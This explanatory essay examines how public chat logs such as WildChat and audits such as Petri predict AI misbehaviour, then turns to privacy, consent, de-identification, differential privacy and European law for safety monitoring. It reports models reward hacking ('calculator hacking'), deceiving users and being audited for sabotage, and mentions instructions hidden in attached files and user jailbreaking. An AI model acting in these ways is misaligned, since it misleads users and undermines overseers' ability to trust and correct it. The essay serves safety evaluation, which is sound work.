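Sheahan and Carroll write that there was little reason to expect these results. The conversations were two to three years old, and Hicke and Tomlinson had found that WildChat over-represents power users.

OpenAI's sample was at least less affected by scripted prompts than the current version of WildChat. It came from the original release, which ends in April 2024, and most of the scripted prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found date from September 2024 or later.

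As with OpenAI's private replays, some of the apparent accuracy comes from some categories being consistently more common than others. To remove this effect, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models separately within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. WildChat therefore reveals differences between models, although chance can easily change a ranking of at most five models.

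The within-category test also makes it unlikely that the agreement comes only from the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged the same share of every model's answers could make WildChat rates resemble real ones, but it couldn't put the models in the right order. A grader could still do that if it flagged one model too often everywhere because of that model's style.

Perhaps these failures depend more on the model than on who is asking. For example, GPT-5.1 did calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, although people had written those prompts long before the model existed. Sheahan and Carroll also found that forecast errors with WildChat were only 1.86 times as large as when they replayed a model on its own real conversations. The poor results for agents show the limits of this explanation, since a model's bad habit can't appear unless someone asks for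 the kind of work that triggers it.

Power users' failure rates may also be close to everyone else's, in which case the excess of power users wouldn't matter much here. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot, and ChatGPT's users may be more like WildChat's. OpenAI's private sample also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, which probably made it more similar to WildChat than ChatGPT traffic as a whole is. Neither OpenAI publication tests these ideas. OpenAI could test them by reweighting WildChat to match ChatGPT's current mix of users and topics, then checking whether the forecasts improve.

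### Ranking models from four laboratories

AI companies can't replay each other's private logs, but they can all use WildChat, a public set of chat logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. Companies have different rules about what their models may say, so Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's categories and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything it considered misaligned. They then ranked the models by how often GPT-5.4 found a problem.

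They compared this ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit. Petri gives an "auditor" model a written scenario, and the auditor tries over several turns to get the tested model to misbehave. Other models, called judges, then score the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 scenarios, two auditors and three judges, so each tested model gets 1,086 sets of scores. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios allow a particular kind of misbehavior.

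The Petri results came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's Jan Leike. Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

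This is surprising because the two tests look very different. Petri's scenarios are designed to bring out deception, sabotage and other serious misconduct. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, and 3 percent of the sample contain only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat scores may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both tests measure something like general quality. The second explanation seems more likely, because a short, ordinary chat gives a model few opportunities for sabotage. The agreement between the two tests would then be weak evidence that a model with a good WildChat score is safe when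 the stakes are high.

Much of the agreement could also come from models improving over time. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became better aligned during 2025. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will match even if the tests have little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. Researchers could also compare WildChat with Petri's separate scores for each kind of behaviour. Anthropic found that Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, for example, while GPT models rarely took drastic action without being asked.

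The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured other OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. The close match with Petri is somewhat reassuring, since strong favouritism would probably have moved OpenAI's models up relative to Anthropic's chart. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

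WildChat has a clear advantage in realism, because real people wrote the prompts. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied how easy it is to tell Petri transcripts from real use. In audits for reward hacking, Petri's transcripts were judged more realistic than the real ones only 4.6 percent of the time. This rose to 32.8 percent when the auditor could use system prompts, tools and code from real products.

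### What a better public dataset would need

The most obvious gap in public chat logs is the use of agents, and researchers have begun to fill it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a tool that publishes their work with agents. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. They are linked to saved versions of the code, so a tester could restore a project to roughly its state at the time, much as OpenAI did for its own coding replays. *SWE-Together* (2026) has turned sessions from SWE-chat and other open collections into a test for coding agents.

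Baumann and colleagues warn that their data comes from early adopters and may not describe other users. It may also leave out some of the worst sessions. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. The researchers calculate that the average would fall to 59 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 20 percent of all sessions and scored zero.

*AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 635,886 sessions from about 40,000 public code projects. It covers agents running on GitHub's servers and includes their prompts, reasoning and tool calls. Access to the reasoning should help outsiders judge whether an agent was being dishonest. But both collections contain only public programming projects, so they can't show how an agent behaves with a company's private code or somebody's email.

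For ordinary chat, a better dataset would have recent, longer conversations and some information about the people in them. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) has all three. Its 1,058 recruited participants chatted with 20 models, including GPT-5.4, and the dataset records their age, education and occupation. The median conversation has eight messages, counting both sides, compared with two in WildChat. Participants also noted why they sent each message, which helps because logs rarely reveal a user's intent.

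The setting was artificial, however. Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks and knew researchers would read everything, which probably discouraged boundary-pushing. The dataset is also small. If a researcher replayed all roughly 8,500 user messages and the answers were independent, a failure would need to occur in at least 0.035 percent of answers to have a 95 percent chance of appearing. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden content OpenAI tracked were rarer than that.

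A public dataset also needs a steady supply of new conversations, because developers can train on the old ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat to show that the dataset was useful for training. A developer that did the same could improve its results on WildChat without making its model much safer elsewhere. SWE-chat partly addresses this problem by continually adding new sessions.

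Finally, someone has to check the new datasets against private traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may be unusually good at predicting how OpenAI's models behave, because it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic or Google could run the same comparison to find out whether WildChat also predicts how their models behave, and they would only have to publish the failure rates, not the conversations.

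## What users have agreed to, and what logs reveal about them

A company that publishes only failure rates keeps its users' conversations from outsiders, but its own staff or models still have to read them. Few users were thinking of a safety evaluation when they wrote those conversations. Privacy policies, account settings and, in Europe, data protection law limit what a developer may do with a chat. They also determine whose chats are included in an evaluation, which affects its results.

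### What three companies may do with consumer chats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a setting that lets consumers choose whether their chats are used to train models. After a consumer opts out, the company can still use their chats for several other purposes.

Opting out keeps new conversations, but not earlier ones, out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI gives four reasons authorised staff and contractors may read chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out removes only the last of these. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

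Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* gives 8 October 2025 as its final effective date. Opting out also excludes a user's earlier chats from future training, but does not affect models already trained on them.

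According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that detect violations, even if the user has opted out of training. The tracking site ConductAtlas compared versions of the policy and found that this exception also covers AI safety research. Anthropic separates flagged chats from the user's ID before training on them, but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules.

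Google calls the setting Keep Activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. Google still stores those chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may read some of them to protect users or the public. Google also uses chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, whether the setting is on or off.

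OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat feedback as a separate permission. When a user gives feedback on one answer, such as a thumbs-down, that permission covers the whole conversation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and can cover the last 24 hours of chats at Google.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the other companies' policies give these storage periods:

| Company | Ordinary chats | Chats kept longer | Uses that continue after an opt-out |
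|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | De-identified chats; content needed for security or legal reasons | Abuse investigations, support, legal matters, feedback |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 5 years for training data and feedback; 2 years for flagged chats; 7 years for their safety scores | Safety work on flagged chats, feedback |
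| Google | 18 months by default | 3 years for chats that a person has reviewed, even if the user deletes them | Safety review, anonymised data, feedback |

None of the settings applies specifically to safety research. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* allows the company to use de-identified data for research, and Anthropic may keep such data for longer than its usual limits. Business customers have stronger protection, because OpenAI uses their data for evaluation and training only if the organisation opts in.

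These periods also limit how far back a developer can search. A better model can find failures that an older one missed, but only in chats that still exist. After a few years, the chats Anthropic still has will come disproportionately from users who allowed training, gave feedback or set off a safety filter.

### What users know about the rules

Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the UK in mid-2024 and found that 53.8 percent did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model. Another 10.5 percent believed that companies didn't do this. Most (76.5 percent) weren't sure whether they could opt out, and only 14.1 percent knew that they could. Awareness may have risen since then, because Anthropic and others have had to notify users about new policies. But leaving a default setting unchanged is hard to treat as consent when most people don't know the setting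 exists.

Many users try to protect their privacy. Among people who used chatbots in their leisure time, 37 percent told Grosse and Ebert that they never entered sensitive information, and another 37 percent removed it at least occasionally. The remaining 26 percent never removed anything. These figures may overstate how careful users are, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with depression may not think of the question as sensitive data.

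In the survey, only 14 percent knew that they could opt out, so the people who had deliberately done so were probably a small and well-informed group. People who rated their knowledge of chatbots more highly had tried jailbreaking more often, though Grosse and Ebert's regression didn't confirm the link. Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether jailbreakers opted out. If jailbreakers did so more than others, a log limited to consenting users would miss some of the most useful conversations.

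### Whose conversations are missing

OpenAI's replay study of ChatGPT excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had opted out of training. It also included no data from products other companies built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI tested its employees' coding sessions separately.

Each exclusion could hide a different kind of failure. People may choose temporary chats for the subjects where a bad answer would hurt them most, such as illness, an abusive partner or thoughts of suicide. Business accounts contain confidential documents that a model might reveal to the wrong colleague. Another company's product may give the model a persona, serve young users or let software act on the model's answers without anyone reading them first.

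Attached files are too common to ignore. In the UK survey, 31 percent of people who used chatbots at work had given one a document, and 26 percent an image. About 39 percent had shared material they hadn't created, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A replay without attachments can't show whether a new model would follow instructions hidden in a file or misread a scanned contract.

Suppose a sample leaves out 10 percent of conversations, and the failure rate in the rest is 10 per 100,000. If the missing conversations fail five times as often, the true rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50, or 14 per 100,000, and the error is tolerable. But the sample contains no evidence for the factor of five. If every missing conversation had failed, the overall rate would be about 10 percent, a thousand times the estimate. Nobody would expect that, but only an assumption about the missing users rules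 it out, because reweighting can't account for people who aren't in the log.

Exceptions for safety review can cause the opposite error. Suppose a log holds a million conversations, 30 percent of them from users who opted out, and a safety filter catches 100 failures. If the developer may study all 100 flagged conversations but otherwise only the 700,000 from consenting users, it might divide 100 by 700,000 and report about 14 failures per 100,000, when the true rate is 10. To avoid this, the developer could exclude opted-out users' flagged conversations when calculating a rate, but still use them to learn what went wrong.

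Developers can also miss failures when their agreements with business customers forbid them to store anything. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, even for customers with such agreements, though it exempts some of these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and a system that doesn't store requests can't connect them. By default, no employee can read the stored data, and reviewers who get access after an automated flag can't erase the record of their access.

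The 30-day rule makes sense for catching attackers, but it doesn't give Anthropic a representative sample of business use, because the company limits human review to controlled cases such as flagged content.

### Removing names and account numbers

The simplest protection is to remove whatever identifies the user. Before its replays, OpenAI automatically deleted account-linked identifiers and other identifying information. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a similar step for chats that users allow the company to train on, along with tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers.

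If a developer removes account numbers from its logs, it can't tell which conversations came from the same person. It then can't work out how many users encountered a failure, or how much a few heavy users influenced the failure rate. It could replace each account number with a random code, which would keep one person's conversations together. But a hundred conversations about someone's job, children and home town may identify that person even if no single conversation does.

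The text can also reveal more than users realise. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying details in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests in WildChat, the public collection of chats. Someone who pastes in a letter to translate may disclose the name and address of a person who has never used the chatbot. Other conversations contained no names but described sexual preferences or drug use in detail, which a search for names and phone numbers would miss.

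Software that removes personal details from text catches only some of them. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Rui Xin and colleagues tested whether someone who already knew a few harmless facts about a person could learn more from cleaned text. A commercial tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74 percent of the information in a medical dataset. Their test is stricter than counting leftover names, and more realistic if the attacker is a colleague or former partner.

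AI has also made it easier to identify people. In early 2026 Tianshi Li of Northeastern University examined 24 interviews with scientists from a collection that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works and so to their authors. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish, and interviews about their research contain more clues than a request for a recipe. But a user who asks a chatbot for help with an unusual project may be just as recognisable.

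A later model may be able to identify people from data that couldn't be used to identify them when a company released it. The company can't recall copies of a public log the way it can delete a private one.

### Publishing groups instead of conversations

Clio, Anthropic's tool for sorting conversations into groups, protects privacy mainly by showing analysts summaries that each cover many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection. First, a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The model that describes each remaining group is also instructed to omit private information, and a final check removes any description that still contains some.

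The researchers define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small organisation or community, such as a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 Claude conversations, they scored the output of each stage for privacy and found no private information in the final groups.

That is a good result from a fairly small test. The paper's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per group. At that size, 5,000 conversations would form only about 50 groups, and finding no leak in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. Even a group summary that contained a leak would usually reveal much less than a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several layers could fail on the same item, which is plausible because most of the layers rely on a language model to recognise private details.

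The minimum group size also protects people only if different accounts belong to different people. An attacker with many accounts might be able to invent enough conversations similar to a target's that the group passed the threshold with only one real person in it. And a summary can harm people without identifying anyone. For example, if it reported that speakers of a minority language often asked about a stigmatised disease, it would reveal something about all of them.

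Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that staff using Clio for research have no access to the raw conversations. The safety version keeps small groups, can link results to accounts, and skips the final privacy check, so its protection comes from limiting who may use it. This is hard to avoid, because an investigator can't stop a spammer without knowing which accounts to close. But the privacy test on the research version doesn't show that the safety version hides anything from the people who use it.

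### Differential privacy

Tamkin and colleagues didn't give Clio a mathematical privacy guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written summaries. The best-known is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Let *D* and *D*′ be two logs that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised method *M* is differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible results,

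P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. Adding a conversation can make a result at most about 11 percent more likely at *ε* = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at *ε* = 1, apart from *δ*, a tiny allowance for cases where the limit doesn't hold. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other conversation in the log, whereas removing names from a log gives no such guarantee.

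In *Urania* (2025), researchers at Google applied this to chatbot conversations. Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private clustering method. It selects keywords for each group, adding random noise to the counts so that no single conversation can determine which words appear. A language model writes the group's description from these keywords alone. Urania was more resistant to a simple test attack than a pipeline modelled on Clio, which lacked the formal guarantee. But the descriptions lose some detail, since a few keywords can't convey how a conversation went wrong.

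Differential privacy adds little error to estimates of prevalence. Suppose a developer finds 200 failures in 200,000 conversations and publishes the count with *ε* = 1. The standard method changes the count by about 1 on average, whereas the sampling error is typically about 14.

Discovery suffers much more. A common method publishes the name of a group only if its count, with noise added, exceeds

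1 + ln(1 ÷ 2*δ*) ÷ *ε*.

With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = one in a million, this threshold is about 14. A new failure that only two people have encountered will almost never appear in the results. This is intended, because any method that reliably revealed the failure would also reveal something about those two people. A developer can therefore share failure rates under differential privacy, but to find rare failures it needs to give a few trusted people or models access to the original conversations.

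A privacy guarantee that covers each conversation separately protects heavy users less. If the guarantee is *ε* = 0.1 per conversation, someone with 200 conversations gets only *ε* = 20 for all of them together. Their data could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of nearly 500 million, which is almost no protection. The usual remedy is to limit how many conversations each person contributes, which also keeps a few heavy users from dominating the failure rate.

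### The AI Dungeon revolt

Users may object to a company reading their logs even when it has legal permission to do so. AI Dungeon, an early product built on OpenAI's GPT-3, was a text game in which players typed whatever they liked and the model continued the story. It appealed to players because it had almost no limits, and many used it for private fantasies.

*Wired* reported in May 2021 that a new monitoring system at OpenAI had revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude, the small company behind the game, to act immediately. In late April Latitude had announced that it was testing an automated filter for such content. It said its staff would review flagged stories to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The review included stories that players had never published.

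Players were furious that the filter interrupted innocent stories, including one that mentioned an eight-year-old laptop, and that employees might read stories they had thought were private. Some cancelled their subscriptions. At about the same time, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had exposed players' stories. *Wired* reported that in a sample of 188,000 adventures obtained through the flaw, 31 percent contained words that suggested sexually explicit content. Latitude fixed the flaw, but players now had evidence that strangers as well as staff could have read their stories.

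Later that year Latitude decided it would no longer flag or ban players over what they typed in unpublished single-player stories, though it would still try to prevent the AI from writing certain material.

Monitoring had found a failure that both companies had good reason to stop, and few of the angry players defended the stories that had prompted the filter. They mostly complained about false alarms and about a rule introduced after they had written their stories. Clear notice at the start would have answered part of this complaint, but it would probably also have changed what people wrote or sent some of them to another product. Users can stop the candid boundary-pushing that a developer relies on to find failures if the developer reads too much of what they write or tells them too late that it does so.

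### Users and bystanders as test subjects

A deeper objection is that software companies release previews to discover failures, and so experiment on the public without the review by an independent committee and the informed consent that medical research would require. The developer knows that some failures exist and that someone will encounter them. Paid testers agree to this. Users accept terms that few of them read, and bystanders, such as a pedestrian near a car running beta software, haven't agreed to anything.

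The philosopher Ibo van de Poel developed this idea in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), which treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and proposes conditions for running one responsibly. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the organisers should monitor the results, be able to stop the experiment, and increase its scale gradually. People exposed to the risks should know about them and have some say.

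Developers reply that they have no other way to learn. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI argued that laboratory work can't predict every way people will use or abuse a system, and that learning from real use is essential to making systems safer over time. This is partly right, because a failure that appears only in ordinary use would otherwise stay hidden until a larger release. But the argument is weaker for the tenth version of a chatbot than for the first. A developer that can replay old conversations or run the new version in shadow mode has other reasonable ways to learn, and should use them before exposing anyone to the new version.

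Staged access greatly reduces the harm. Suppose a failure seriously hurts one user in every 10,000 sessions. A preview needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and about three people will be hurt during those sessions. If the developer instead opens the system to everyone, at a million sessions a day, and takes two days to notice the failure, about 200 people will be hurt. This assumes that preview users meet the failure as often as everyone else and that somebody reads their reports, which didn't happen in Microsoft's early trial in India.

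Even three injuries may be too many if a company could have prevented them. Bystanders can't join or leave a preview, so staged access protects them only by reducing how many of them are exposed. Companies should therefore set a higher standard for systems that can hurt people who aren't using them. An email agent, for example, can leak the secrets of everyone who has written to its owner.

Giving users notice does more to respect them than to protect them. Users who see a label such as "preview" learn that the product may fail but not how, and the UK survey suggests that many wouldn't know what happens to their data either. A short message before the first chat, with a real choice about safety research, would be better than a clause in a policy. But asking for consent this way would shrink the sample and might make people more cautious, leaving the developer with less realistic data.

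The objection applies more strongly to early release than to studying the logs afterwards. Once a user has run into a failure, ignoring the logs would protect that person's privacy but leave the next user exposed to the same danger. The users who supplied the evidence have a fair claim to at least a fixed product, and perhaps to payment if their report leads to a fix.

### European law on reuse and monitoring

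The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, and consent is one of six. OpenAI relies mainly on a different ground, "legitimate interests", for improving models and for research, and Google does the same for much of its work on models and safety. Anthropic claims legitimate interests and scientific research, with consent for feedback, according to the policy text that ConductAtlas captured. A regulator or court may disagree with the companies' positions.

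A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-part test. The interest must be lawful and real, using the data must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developing and deploying AI models can pass this test, depending on the case.

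Finding dangerous failures is clearly a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because a developer that could get the same estimate from 200,000 de-identified conversations would struggle to justify using millions of identifiable ones. The third part depends partly on what users can reasonably expect. The board considers that publishing a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to create that expectation, so a finding that more than half of regular users didn't know their data was being reused counts against the companies.

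Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. To use information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life, a company needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research with legal safeguards. Chat logs are full of such information, and much of it is about people other than the user. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but a log without names is still personal data if someone could realistically identify people from it.

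By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter commits these companies to monitor their models after release. It suggests methods that include collecting feedback from end users, providing anonymous reporting channels, offering rewards for finding bugs, and analysing logs in ways that preserve privacy.

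The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a duty to monitor doesn't allow companies to read everything. The Act also requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, but those rules cover systems that aren't yet on the market, and they usually wouldn't apply to a public chatbot preview. The code gives companies considerable freedom in how they monitor, but user feedback and bug reports alone wouldn't show how often a failure happens.
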